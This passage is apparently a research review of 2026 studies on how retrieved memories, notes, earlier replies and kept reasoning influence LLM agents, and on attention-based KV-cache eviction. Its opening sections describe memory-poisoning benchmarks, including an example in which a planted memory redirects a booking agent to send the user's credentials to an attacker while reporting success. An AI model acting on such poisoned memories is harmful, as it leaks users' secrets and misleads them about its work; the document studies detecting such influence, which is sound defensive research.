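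Each pair of runs produces four yes-or-no labels. One records whether the next action changed, meaning that the agent chose a different tool, filled in different arguments, or planned a different set or order of calls. The other three are outcome labels, which record whether a successful attack now fails, whether a policy violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. Separating action from outcome is useful because one can change without the other. For example, an agent might search with different words after the rewrite and still send a password to the wrong address. The outcome labels count only improvements, so if neutralizing a memory made a successful task fail, all three would be "no" even though the memory mattered.

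The test used three benchmarks with poisoned memories and three agent models. Pan and colleagues scored detectors by AUPRC, which measures how well a ranking puts the few true cases ahead of the many others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the proportion of true cases. Random ranking scored between 0.027 and 0.106, so about 3% to 11% of the retrieved memories were labeled as causing drift. The benchmarks contain planted memories and the rewriting removes only content that looks harmful, so these percentages don't estimate how many ordinary memories affect an agent's actions.

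Replaying the rest of the run for every retrieved memory is too slow for a live agent. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four labels from the information available before the agent acts. Its AUPRC was 0.21 to 0.61, depending on the benchmark and agent. The best language model they prompted to rank the memories, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, scored 0.11 to 0.48. The trained predictor had an advantage because it learned from other runs on the same benchmarks. On the benchmark where harmful memories were rarest, the predictor scored at most 0.24, so it would still raise many false alarms.

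Prediction also depended on the agent's history. Leaving out the history lowered the predictor's AUPRC on a benchmark of driving decisions from 0.61 to 0.47, and shuffling it lowered the AUPRC to 0.39. A memory's risk evidently depends on when in the task the agent retrieves it, so a single fixed score for each stored memory would lose information.

### Why relevance can mislead

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that books flights and retrieves five memories. One is harmless but looks suspicious because it closely matches the request, receives high attention from the agent, and has unusual wording, which gives it a high perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text). Another looks routine but gives an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there while reporting a successful booking. Neutralizing this second memory is the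 only change that prevents the leak.

Relevance, perplexity and attention all describe a single run, so they don't show what would have happened without the memory. A memory can match the current request perfectly but add nothing, because it repeats something the agent already knows.

*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of how often this happens than one airline case can. It uses 1,041 paired replays on 45 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The two replays in each pair started from the same state and differed only in whether one memory was in the context. *MemCredit* then compared the rewards the agent obtained. The rank correlation between a memory's relevance and its effect on reward was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.073 to 0.077. The correlation also changed sign, from −0.19 in one part of the data to 0.14 in another.

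In 86.9% of the pairs, the memory made no measurable difference. The average effect was 0.176 when the agent was in a failure state and 0.029 otherwise, which makes sense if a record of what went wrong helps the agent avoid repeating it. Some of the memories with no measured effect may still have changed the agent's action, because an agent that takes a different action but gets the same reward counts as unchanged. Guo and colleagues also say that the figures come from removing memories from the full set of candidates, where another memory may contain the same information.

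They then trained a model to predict these effects and used it to choose which memories the agent saw. With 500 tokens available for memories, the agent solved 86.6% of 134 new tasks, compared with 65.7% when a keyword search chose the memories. This advantage held for most of the agent models they tried, but keyword search did slightly better with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 50 steps.

### Two passages that each suffice

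Suppose a second tool result repeats the account number shortly after the first. If the agent needs only one copy to make the payment, removing either one alone changes nothing. A tester who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and a program that deletes every passage with a score of zero will delete both copies.

Revealing the history piece by piece instead gives all the credit to the first copy, which raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97, and none to the second, which doesn't raise it further. The credit depends on which copy came first, even if the agent actually read the number from the later one.

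We can compare this with the opposite situation, in which two passages are useless separately and the agent needs both, for example two halves of an account number. The table gives the credit for the first and second passage in log-probability, with 0.02 and 0.97 again as the two possible probabilities:

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when revealed in order | 3.88 and 0 | 0 and 3.88 |
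| Drop when removed alone | 0 and 0 | 3.88 and 3.88 |
| Shapley value | 1.94 and 1.94 | 1.94 and 1.94 |

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a passage's gain over every order in which the passages could arrive. Shah estimates it from random samples to divide credit among the steps of an agent's run. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but it gives the same numbers in both columns. Deleting one passage is harmless in the first column and prevents the payment in the second, so someone deciding what to delete needs to know which column applies. Finding out requires removing the passages separately and then together.

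(Drop as Qian and colleagues compute it is a partial exception. They remove a sentence from the history up to its own component, before any later copy has arrived, so the first copy would still score 3.88. That would be an accurate description of an earlier moment, but a poor guide to what the agent needs at the time of the payment.)

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem in questions about long documents such as financial reports, where a chart and a sentence often give the same figure. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and covered parts of the pages. When they covered the location that the benchmark lists as the source, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had marked, 20–53% stayed correct. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed location was covered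 but became wrong when all the marked copies were covered.

These percentages come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues selected the questions because the context contained a copy of the relevant fact. In a broader sample from the same benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had such a copy. Two of the four models also failed a check set in advance, because too many of their answers stayed correct when facts that supposedly had no copy were covered. In many of those cases the researchers had missed a copy, which makes the measured effect of redundancy too small. None of the models was acting as an agent, but an agent's context is probably at least as repetitive, since it contains both tool results and the agent's notes on them.

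Random deletions don't solve this either. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite split the credit between copies, so a passage with a copy received about a third of the score of a passage without one. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a related weakness in using deletion to find a claim's source. Removing one passage at a time had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.51 on the one model tested. AUROC is the chance that a true case gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model can produce the same claim from another passage or from what it learned in training, so removing the source it used lowers the claim's probability only a little.

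Removing all the copies of a fact together shows whether the agent depends on it but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model read. This method also requires finding every copy. Covering the copies found by their automatic search, in which a model checked each candidate, had 78% of the effect of covering all the marked ones. Covering every block that contained a key number or phrase removed the answers at least as well, but it covered three times the area, and only about a quarter of the extra blocks were real copies. Guo and colleagues avoid the search by testing a memory alongside different selections of the other memories, some of which leave out the duplicate.

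### Unnatural contexts and chance

A deletion can also change the action by leaving the model with a context it would never normally receive. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the example of deleting the user's question. This disrupts the output regardless of the evidence in the context, so the question can be assigned nearly all the importance.

Both stages of Qian and colleagues' method create such odd contexts. They measure how likely the final action is early in the sequence, when the agent would normally do something else. The invoice agent would look up the account before paying, so the payment's probability after the user's request is low partly because it is too early to pay. To compute the hold score, they show the model a single sentence with no instructions or task.

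Deleting text also shortens the context and shifts what follows, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their measured effects may include the effects of both changes. Replacing the text with a passage of similar length would reduce this problem. Pan and colleagues' rewriting does so to some extent, but it depends on another model's judgment of what is harmful. Removing the same amount of unrelated text is a useful control. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines of the same total area, 3.7–10.1% of the answers changed.

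Outcomes can differ between runs even when nothing is deleted. When GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in that study, received identical inputs twice, its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 3% of the control questions. Guo and colleagues warn that reusing a random seed doesn't make the hardware's arithmetic repeatable. Even rare chance differences can make up a large share of DriftGuard's positive labels, because most memories there have no effect. If two unchanged runs differed by chance 10% of the time, at least two of three pairs would differ 2.8% of the time, which would be enough to produce the lowest share of drift-causing memories that Pan and colleagues found. The labels can't all be due to chance, since the predictor does far better than random ranking. Comparing pairs of unchanged runs would show how much of the 3% to 11% is noise.

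### One action and the turns after it

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which tests changes to how an agent manages its context, limits each replay to one decision. It keeps the earlier history fixed and changes only the model's input at that point, because a full rerun is expensive and may diverge for unrelated reasons. This makes the comparison much cleaner but doesn't measure effects on later actions.

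For example, the invoice agent's currency remark would score highly for its effect on writing the plan file at turn 5, but you couldn't tell from that score that the remark will spoil three payments. Shah reports that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on the action, so scoring only the visible mistake will often lead to an intermediate note.

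Pan and colleagues continue their runs to the end, so their outcome labels can capture later effects. The labels can show that neutralizing a memory at turn 5 prevented a leak at turn 40, but not whether the memory influenced the turns in between or would have kept influencing later ones. Guo and colleagues remove a memory only from the current prompt. If the agent retrieves it again on the next turn and recovers, the measured effect may be zero even though the agent would have failed if the memory had been missing for the whole task.

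## Changing what is kept between turns

To measure what a passage contributes over a whole task, a tester has to change what later turns receive and let the agent continue. Experiments from 2026 do this with an agent's reasoning, earlier replies, stored experience and notes. Some of the text carried between turns made little difference. In other cases, erasing a few notes made many runs fail, or text seems to have kept affecting the agent after it was deleted.

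### Reasoning written now and reasoning kept

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. The harness can delete that reasoning after the agent acts or leave it in the context for later turns. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separately measure how much an agent gains from reasoning on the current turn and how much it gains from having its earlier reasoning in context.

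Their agent manages three log files and a report. It should archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on one file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent therefore has to work out the current locks from the opening list and the later events. Every condition keeps that list, the announcements and the agent's own commands in the context, so the information needed to work out the locks remains even when the agent's reasoning is deleted.

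The main measure is the violation rate $V$. Out of all attempts to move or delete a file that is still waiting to be archived, it is the share aimed at a locked file. The two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning}) - V(\text{reasoning deleted after each turn})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning deleted after each turn}) - V(\text{reasoning kept})$$

The table gives the violation rates in percent. Each condition had 500 episodes for Qwen3-8B in the main test and 300 in the other runs.

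| Run | No reasoning | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain text | 27.1 | 17.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, plain text | 32.6 | 32.4 | 18.9 |

For Qwen3-8B in the main test, generating reasoning lowers the rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping it lowers the rate by another 0.5, which chance could explain. Mouseli and Moayedi repeatedly resampled whole episodes and recalculated the ratio of the second reduction to the first, $\Delta_{\text{ret}}/\Delta_{\text{gen}}$. It was below 7.6% in 95% of the resamples. For Qwen3.5-9B the same bound is 44%, so the benefit from keeping reasoning could still be nearly half as large as the benefit from generating it. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping the reasoning does help, lowering the rate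 by 2.8 points, and the bound is 21%.

The last two rows look quite different. Qwen3-8B-Base is the model before chat training and has no chat format, so the researchers gave it the history as plain text. They then tested the ordinary Qwen3-8B with the same prompts. Instructing the base model to reason helps only when its earlier reasoning stays in its context, in which case its violation rate falls by more than 13 points.

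The likely explanation is that both models mostly stopped reasoning when their history showed only commands. With earlier reasoning deleted, 82% of the base model's turns and 87% of the ordinary model's contained fewer than 20 characters of reasoning, compared with 16% and 13% when it was kept. The earlier reasoning seems to have worked mainly as an example that led the model to reason again. In the chat format, the harness opens a space for reasoning on every turn, so the model doesn't need the example.

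Even in the chat format, the kept text can affect how well the agent does the task when it has little effect on violations. Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task without a violation in 65% of episodes when it kept its reasoning and 53% when it didn't. Much of this gain seems to come from locking the report before the end. Among episodes in which the report was unlocked at some point, the agent finished with it locked 13.8 percentage points more often when it could read its earlier reasoning. Counting only illegal moves would miss this difference. Qwen3-8B shows no such gain, but it wrote less new reasoning per turn when it could see its old reasoning, about 3,600 characters instead of 8,300.

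Kept text also has a much larger effect on an agent that doesn't reason on the current turn. Mouseli and Moayedi rebuilt the prompts for 400 saved decisions per model, with and without the agent's earlier notes and reasoning. When the agent had to act immediately, keeping this text cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. When the agent reasoned first, violations were at or below 1 per 100 with or without it. Part of the reduction came from the agent doing less. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 correct moves of log files when it had its old text but no current reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned and had only its commands to read.

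A kept note can also cause errors once the facts change. In 75 cases for each model, a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. Reasoning on the current turn reduced the 31 to 21, but the agent still often failed to take the new event into account.

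Reasoning can have a very large effect on the turn in which it is written. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history. When the file was locked and the reasoning matched, Qwen3-8B never tried to move it in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it tried in 43 of them, though the file system refuses to move a locked file. In the standard chat format, the harness would delete that reasoning before the next turn, but the command it led to would stay in the context.

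Both models are from Qwen, the environment is tiny, and the comparison of reasoning with no reasoning also changes how much computation the model does. The most important limit is that the complete record of events always stays in the context. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that earlier reasoning may be more useful to an agent whose harness deletes or summarizes its observations.

### Earlier replies in real conversations

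Deleting the assistant's earlier replies from a chat is a similar test on a larger body of text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used recorded conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, covering mathematics, coding, science, business, education and creative writing. For each user message after the first, a model answered once with the full history and once with a reduced one. In the most relevant version, the reduced history kept all the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder. GPT-5 then compared the two answers for quality and for staying on topic. The test covered four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2.

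Removing the model's replies lowered quality modestly and left the answers about equally on topic. Keeping only the most recent exchange often worked as well as keeping everything, and replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it whole. The researchers report that each of these two methods shortened the context by roughly a factor of eight. Deleting the user's messages as well as the replies did substantial damage, so some of the history was clearly useful.

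This is partly because later messages often don't depend on earlier ones. A language model classified 36.4% of user requests as answerable from the current message alone. Others referred back only to something the user had written. In one conversation, the user described some storage drives, read the assistant's proposed layout, and then listed new requirements that were specific enough for a model to start from scratch.

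Old replies can also mislead a model. One user asked for code to plot data with one method, UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model carried over a distance setting from the old code, which caused a bug in the new code. The new code was correct when the old code was removed from the context. In other cases, the model needs the old reply. When a user complained that the second of several references wasn't working, a model had to see the earlier reply to know which reference that was. The average difference can therefore be near zero even when many replies help and many others hurt.

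Swapping replies for summaries shortened the new answers by about a quarter, so the old replies had been affecting what the models wrote, even though the judge didn't rate the longer answers as better. Huang and colleagues also took the history from the recordings, so in the main test a model was usually reading another model's replies. When they gave each model its own replies instead, removing them often didn't lower the quality of the answers.

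We should be careful about applying this to agents. Each comparison covers a single answer to a message the user had already written, so it can't show what effects would accumulate if the replies were missing for the rest of the conversation. An invoice agent's earlier messages also contain tool calls, and one of them may hold the only remaining copy of an account number.

### Records of past tasks and the lessons drawn from them

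Some agents save experience from finished tasks and read part of it when a similar task arrives. This experience can take the form of raw records, which list step by step what the agent saw and did in earlier successful attempts, or condensed lessons, which are general advice a model has drawn from successes and failures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with each form in turn and measured how often the agent still succeeded.

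They removed the contents of the records but kept the heading that introduces them, shuffled the steps, or substituted records from unrelated tasks. For the lessons, they removed the contents in the same way, garbled key terms, substituted irrelevant advice, or replaced the text with meaningless symbols. In a separate condition, they left out the whole section, including the heading. The tests used four existing agent systems on nine benchmarks, with models ranging from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

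When an agent had both raw records and lessons, removing the records lowered success considerably on most tasks, as did emptying them or replacing them with unrelated ones. Most changes to the lessons had little or no effect, including garbling them, replacing them with irrelevant ones, and removing them. The records still mattered more than the lessons across Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one of the systems, each model writes its own lessons, so the larger models presumably had better ones.

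The raw records might have made the lessons unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues checked this with ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Leaving out the lessons section lowered success on all four groups of website tasks. But replacing the lessons with garbled text, irrelevant advice or symbols made hardly any difference, and sometimes raised success slightly.

Leaving the section out suggests that the agent uses the lessons, but replacing their content suggests that it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues think the benefit may come from the presence of a block of text or from its style. With only the first test, a researcher would have attributed the benefit to the advice itself.

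They give three reasons why agents ignore lessons: many lessons are too vague to determine an action, agents rely more on the immediate context than on what they have retrieved, and on some tasks the model's existing knowledge is enough. The last reason fits the exceptions, two hard sets of exam questions on which the models were about equally sensitive to records and lessons.

A result from Mouseli and Moayedi fits the first reason. They sorted the sentences in the agent's earlier notes by type and kept only certain types. Without current reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B committed 6 violations per 100 decisions when the kept sentences gave only a file's lock state, and 2 when they also included an action word such as "move" or "check". For Qwen3-8B, the difference was too small to be clear. Agents plausibly make better use of text that is close to a usable action than of text from which they still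 have to derive one.

However, the success rate over a whole benchmark isn't a fair test of every lesson, because a lesson such as "ask for approval before large payments" doesn't apply to many of the tasks. The results show that lessons of the usual kind add little to average success, but agents may still read them.

### Notes that survive a reset

The results change when the stored text is all that remains of an earlier part of the same task. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to use ordinary files as memory. The four environments are online shopping, software repair, research questions, and building machine-learning models. During long runs, the harness replaces the context, and the agent must write a handover note before each replacement. It can also keep other memory files, and all of these files last until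 the end of the episode.

To test whether the content of those files matters, the researchers stopped each eligible test run immediately after its first context replacement and made three copies of it. The first copy kept its memory files. The second had blank files with the same names. In the third, the files contained notes of about the same length from another task in the same environment. The task state, new context, all other files, sampling state and remaining budget were identical across the three copies.

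Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and swapping them lowered it by 11.5. Both changes reduced success in all four environments. Because the copies had the same past and differed only in what the files contained, this isolates the effect of the notes much better than comparing runs that happened to have good notes with runs that didn't. In that comparison, a more capable run might both write better notes and succeed for other reasons.

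Blanking the notes lowered performance by 29.4 points in shopping, compared with an average of 9.0 points in the other three environments. In shopping, the agent makes six purchases that depend on one another, and the environment clears the conversation between them, so the agent has to get the customer's requirements and earlier choices from the files. Swapping the notes lowered performance most on research questions, by 16.7 points.

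Wrong notes did less harm on average than blank ones, which is a little surprising. Notes from another task in the same environment might still contain useful reminders about how the tools work, or the agent might notice the mismatch and start over, but we can't determine which from the success rates.

Several details affect how far the 14.1-point effect generalizes. Luo and colleagues trained this agent with rewards that favored good use of files, so it probably depends on its notes more than an agent without that training would. Only runs in which the agent had written something before the first reset were eligible. In the machine-learning environment, resets happened 0.38 times per run over 128 tasks, so at most 49 runs can have qualified, yet this environment counts for a quarter of the average. The measured effect might also be too small, because the test program did the compulsory rereading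 of the handover note and hid the result in all three copies. The notes could presumably help only if the agent opened a file again later.

A second experiment in the same study shows that removing something an agent has learned to rely on can lower its performance by disrupting its habits, as well as by taking away information. Luo and colleagues allowed the fully trained agent no memory file except the handover note. Its success rate in shopping fell to zero because it kept trying to write its usual files. An agent trained under this restriction from the start learned to put everything into the note, and averaged 41.8% over the four environments, compared with 54.4% for the agent with all its files.

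These handover notes, like the lessons that Zhao and colleagues tested, are short texts written by a model about earlier events. The lessons give general advice that the model may already have learned, whereas a handover note contains facts about a particular customer or bug that the agent may not be able to find anywhere else after a reset.

### Influence after the text has gone

The note experiment is one example of influence that outlasts the original text. When the researchers copied a run, the conversation from before the reset had left the context, but its turns could still affect the rest of the run through the memory files, the work the agent had already done, and anything the new context repeated. Blanking the files closes the first route, so the 14.1 points are an indirect effect of turns the agent can no longer read.

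A deleted passage may also keep influencing an agent that writes no notes, because the agent imitates its own replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that models treat their earlier replies as examples to follow, even when those replies weren't working. Suppose an agent in a maze is shown only the last six rounds, each an observation and a reply, and settles on a poor way of searching in round 1. That round is still visible when the agent writes rounds 2 to 7, and some of those replies will probably repeat the approach. In round 8 the original is gone, but any replies that repeated its approach are still visible. The approach can survive for as long as each reply imitates the ones before it. The early moves also changed the agent's position in the maze, which deleting their text doesn't undo.

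To weaken this chain, Wan and colleagues let the context grow to about twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. They call this clipping. They compared it with a sliding window of six rounds, which is about as long on average, and with the full history. The test used eight environments, including a maze, household tasks, web shopping and several games. Average scores out of 100 were:

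| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did worst with the full history, even though it contains everything the other versions contain. The biggest gap was in the maze, where Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full history and 83 with clipping.

Clipping seems to beat the six-round window because it regularly makes the context very short, leaving the agent few old replies to imitate. The agent also sometimes sees almost twelve rounds instead of six, but this does not seem to explain the advantage on its own. When Qwen3-8B's harness let the context reach at most six rounds before cutting it back to one, the score was 68.7, still well above that of the six-round window. When the harness kept eleven rounds at each cut, which makes clipping almost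 the same as a sliding window, the score fell to 60.7.

Wan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose when it saw only recent rounds over those it chose in the same situations with its full history. The training used no information about which actions worked better, but the model's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. This suggests that the older rounds had been changing the agent's choices, more often for the worse. The same training made almost no difference for Llama3.1-8B, so the effect may depend on the model.

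These comparisons give only indirect evidence that a particular reply still influences the agent after leaving the window. Such lasting influence would explain why the sliding window does worse than clipping, but an occasional fresh start might also help for some other reason. A more direct test is to change what happened in the early rounds and follow the agent after those rounds have left the window.

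Keeping old text can also help. GPT-4o-mini scored 62 on the household tasks with its full history and 54.5 with clipping. On a harder test that requires long web searches, the best rule kept six rounds at each cut and scored 29.3, compared with 25.0 when the cut removed everything. Wan and colleagues warn that clipping can make an agent fail when it needs a fact from an early round. The invoice agent's approval limit would be such a fact if the user had mentioned it only once in conversation.

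### Replacing one reply at a time

Clearing a whole history can't show which part of it caused the harm. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) go through a conversation one reply at a time, with a method they call Turn Surgery. The conversations come from a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. The tasks include writing code, database queries and function calls, solving mathematics problems, describing data and summarizing documents. They test five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

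Suppose a finished conversation has seven replies. The researchers leave the first two alone, replace the third with the word "Acknowledged", and send the recorded user messages again from that point. The model writes new fourth to seventh replies, and the benchmark scores the last one. The researchers then restore the third reply and do the same with another. The change in score is close to the replaced reply's total effect because the model rewrites every later reply. However, the user's messages stay the same, and a real user might have responded differently.

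Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They made 1,440 replacements, about six per conversation. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of the replacements left the final score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement raised the score in 151 of the conversations, and more than one did in 100 of those. On tasks scored as pass or fail, replacing a single reply turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations.

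A reply's position predicted very little about the effect of replacing it. The correlation between that effect and the reply's distance from the final request was −0.005. Replacing earlier replies helped slightly more than replacing later ones, with a correlation of −0.139. Deleting the oldest replies first would therefore remove many that make no difference and leave many harmful ones in place.

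The small share of harmful replacements is partly a result of how the researchers chose the conversations. From the pass-or-fail tasks they took only failures, which can't get worse. All the decreases therefore came from the other 80 conversations, which have graded scores. Replacement lowered the score in 10.8% of the whole set but in about 32% of those 80, although some of the decreases may have been tiny.

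Some of the successes may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues compare each altered conversation with the original run, not with unchanged reruns. The original runs were selected because they had gone badly, so some would presumably have gone better on a second attempt with nothing changed. If an unchanged rerun succeeded 10% of the time, and six attempts were independent, 47% of the conversations would contain at least one success by luck, close to the 48% that Li and colleagues found. The 10% is illustrative, but their own check suggests that luck matters. When they repeated 60 replacements that had shown large effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect (helping, hurting or doing nothing) in all three runs, even though the temperature was zero.

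A broader test by the same researchers is less prone to selection bias because it included both good and bad conversations. In 2,973 conversations, they replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate only the final reply. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply gave almost the same improvement as using it once, so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter context.

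That rise of 0.027 combines much larger changes in both directions. Among conversations scored as pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. About 26% of the outcomes changed, for a net gain of 6 percentage points. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on code, where an earlier draft may be useful. They also fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2, averaged over tasks. Some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such large opposite changes on function calls and code.

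### How far the results agree

All of this evidence counts against measuring a text's effect by how long it stays in the context. Reasoning that stayed for a whole episode changed the violation rate by half a point, while reasoning that existed for one turn could determine whether the agent moved a locked file. Kept text can also help or harm. The same kind of note protected an agent when the note was accurate but led the agent to move locked files once the note was out of date.

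Whether the agent could find the information elsewhere could explain most of the differences between the studies. Mouseli and Moayedi left every event in the context, and Huang and colleagues left all the user's messages, so deleting the model's own text removed little that the model couldn't work out again. After Luo and colleagues' resets, there was often no other source, and losing the notes hurt performance. A single experiment that varied both the notes and the underlying history would test this explanation much better than a comparison across studies. Mouseli and Moayedi did part of this experiment when they stopped the agent from working things out on the current turn, and found that its old notes then became valuable.

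The explanation doesn't cover two cases in which text affected the agent's behaviour without supplying a fact the agent needed. The base model's old reasoning helped because it prompted new reasoning, and ReasoningBank's lessons section helped even when it contained nonsense.

We can't rank the effects by size across the studies, because half a percentage point of illegal moves, a judge's preference between two answers and 14.1 points of task success are different quantities. The studies also use different models, many of them small. The runs are fairly short too. Mouseli and Moayedi's longest episodes have 16 turns, and Luo and colleagues allow at most 42 actions. An agent that works for hundreds of turns has more chances both to copy an early mistake and to correct it.

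The evidence that text can keep influencing an agent after it is removed from the context is strongest when a note carries that influence across a reset. Self-imitation is also plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct. It is harder to tell how long such influence lasts, because the relevant experiments score only the outcome rather than each turn.

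## Attention scores and what the cache keeps

A server that runs short of memory also has to remove parts of what an agent has read. It needs a score that it can compute while the model is running, because it can't replay the task to find out which parts matter. Since 2023, researchers have often built that score from attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one.

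### Why some tokens have to go

The key-value cache grows with every token, so an eviction policy sets a budget, say 1,000 tokens per layer, and deletes entries whenever the cache exceeds it. In an ordinary computer cache, a wrong choice only causes a delay, because the computer can fetch the missing item again. The best possible rule for such a cache is Belady's algorithm, which evicts the item whose next use lies furthest in the future. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *H2O* that this guarantee doesn't carry over to language models, where each new token depends on the ones before it. An eviction can change what the model writes next, and therefore which entries it will use.

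In *On the Limits of Learned Importance Scoring for KV Cache Compression*, Steele (2026) suggests that this circularity makes future attention hard to predict. A small network trained to predict it from the cache entries was no better than random selection at choosing which entries to evict. This is weak evidence because the test used one model with 1.1 billion parameters and at most 2,048 tokens of context.

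### How attention came to stand for importance

When the model processes token $t$, each attention head gives every cached token $i$ a weight and mixes the stored values in proportion:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{z_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{t,j}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} v_i$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ measures how well the new token's query matches token $i$'s key, $v_i$ is token $i$'s value, and $o_t$ is the head's output. The weights sum to 1. A token with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the output, so deleting it looks safe.

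H2O adds up the attention weights that each token has received so far, $s_i = \sum_{t>i} \alpha_{t,i}$. It keeps the tokens with the highest totals, which Zhang and colleagues call heavy hitters, along with the most recent tokens. In OPT, an early family of open models, they found that over 95% of the attention weights in almost every layer were negligible, and that a few tokens received most of the attention. Masking those tokens severely reduced accuracy, but OPT-30B performed about as well on six tasks with only the heavy hitters and recent tokens as with the full cache. Totals of past attention also worked as well as totals that included future attention, which isn't available during generation.

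Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Scissorhands*, state the assumption behind such rules as the "persistence of importance" hypothesis. It holds that a token will have a significant influence on a future step only if it had a substantial influence on some earlier step. In their test, "influence" means attention. A token is pivotal for position $t$ if its weight there exceeds the average, $1/t$. They split texts in half and computed

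$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}$$

where $E$ contains the first-half tokens that were pivotal for some position in the first half, and $F$ those that were pivotal for some position in the second half. In OPT models the ratio was above 95% in most layers, with dips in the later ones. $E$ was also much smaller than the first half itself, so the high ratio wasn't trivial.

Suppose the first half has 1,000 tokens, $E$ has 300 and $F$ has 200, of which 190 are also in $E$. The ratio is 95%. Only 10 tokens in $F$ become pivotal for the first time late in the text, and a cache that kept only $E$ would have lost them. However, 110 of the 300 tokens in $E$ never get above-average attention again.

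Liu and colleagues also explain, for a simplified one-layer model, why attention should persist. The output $o_t$ carries the values of the attended tokens into the next step with little change, so the next query tends to match the same keys. *LongFlow* (2026) relies on the similar observation that neighbouring queries are alike, which keeps attention stable from one token to the next. Both arguments give good reason to expect persistence within a paragraph, but weaker reason to expect it across an agent's turns, because a new tool result can change the subject.

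*Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) compared four scores on school mathematics problems, and simple accumulated attention beat more elaborate versions that adjusted for the size of the values or for redundancy. The test had only 50 problems and evicted only 5% of the cache. Still, together with the persistence ratio and the collapse after masking, the result is reasonable evidence that attention, which takes little compute to use as a score, is a guide to what a model will attend to again soon.

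### Tokens that draw attention whatever they say

The first few tokens of a text usually receive a lot of attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
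| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Because attention weights must sum to 1, a head has to assign weight to some tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first few, so heads usually learn to put the weight there. Xiao and colleagues call these first tokens attention sinks. When they trained small models with a meaningless placeholder at the start of every text, keeping that single token as a sink was enough.

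Deleting the cache entries for the attention sinks at the start of the text ruins the model's predictions, but replacing those words with line breaks changes almost nothing. So if an agent's system prompt begins "You are an assistant", heavy attention to "You" doesn't show that the instruction matters.

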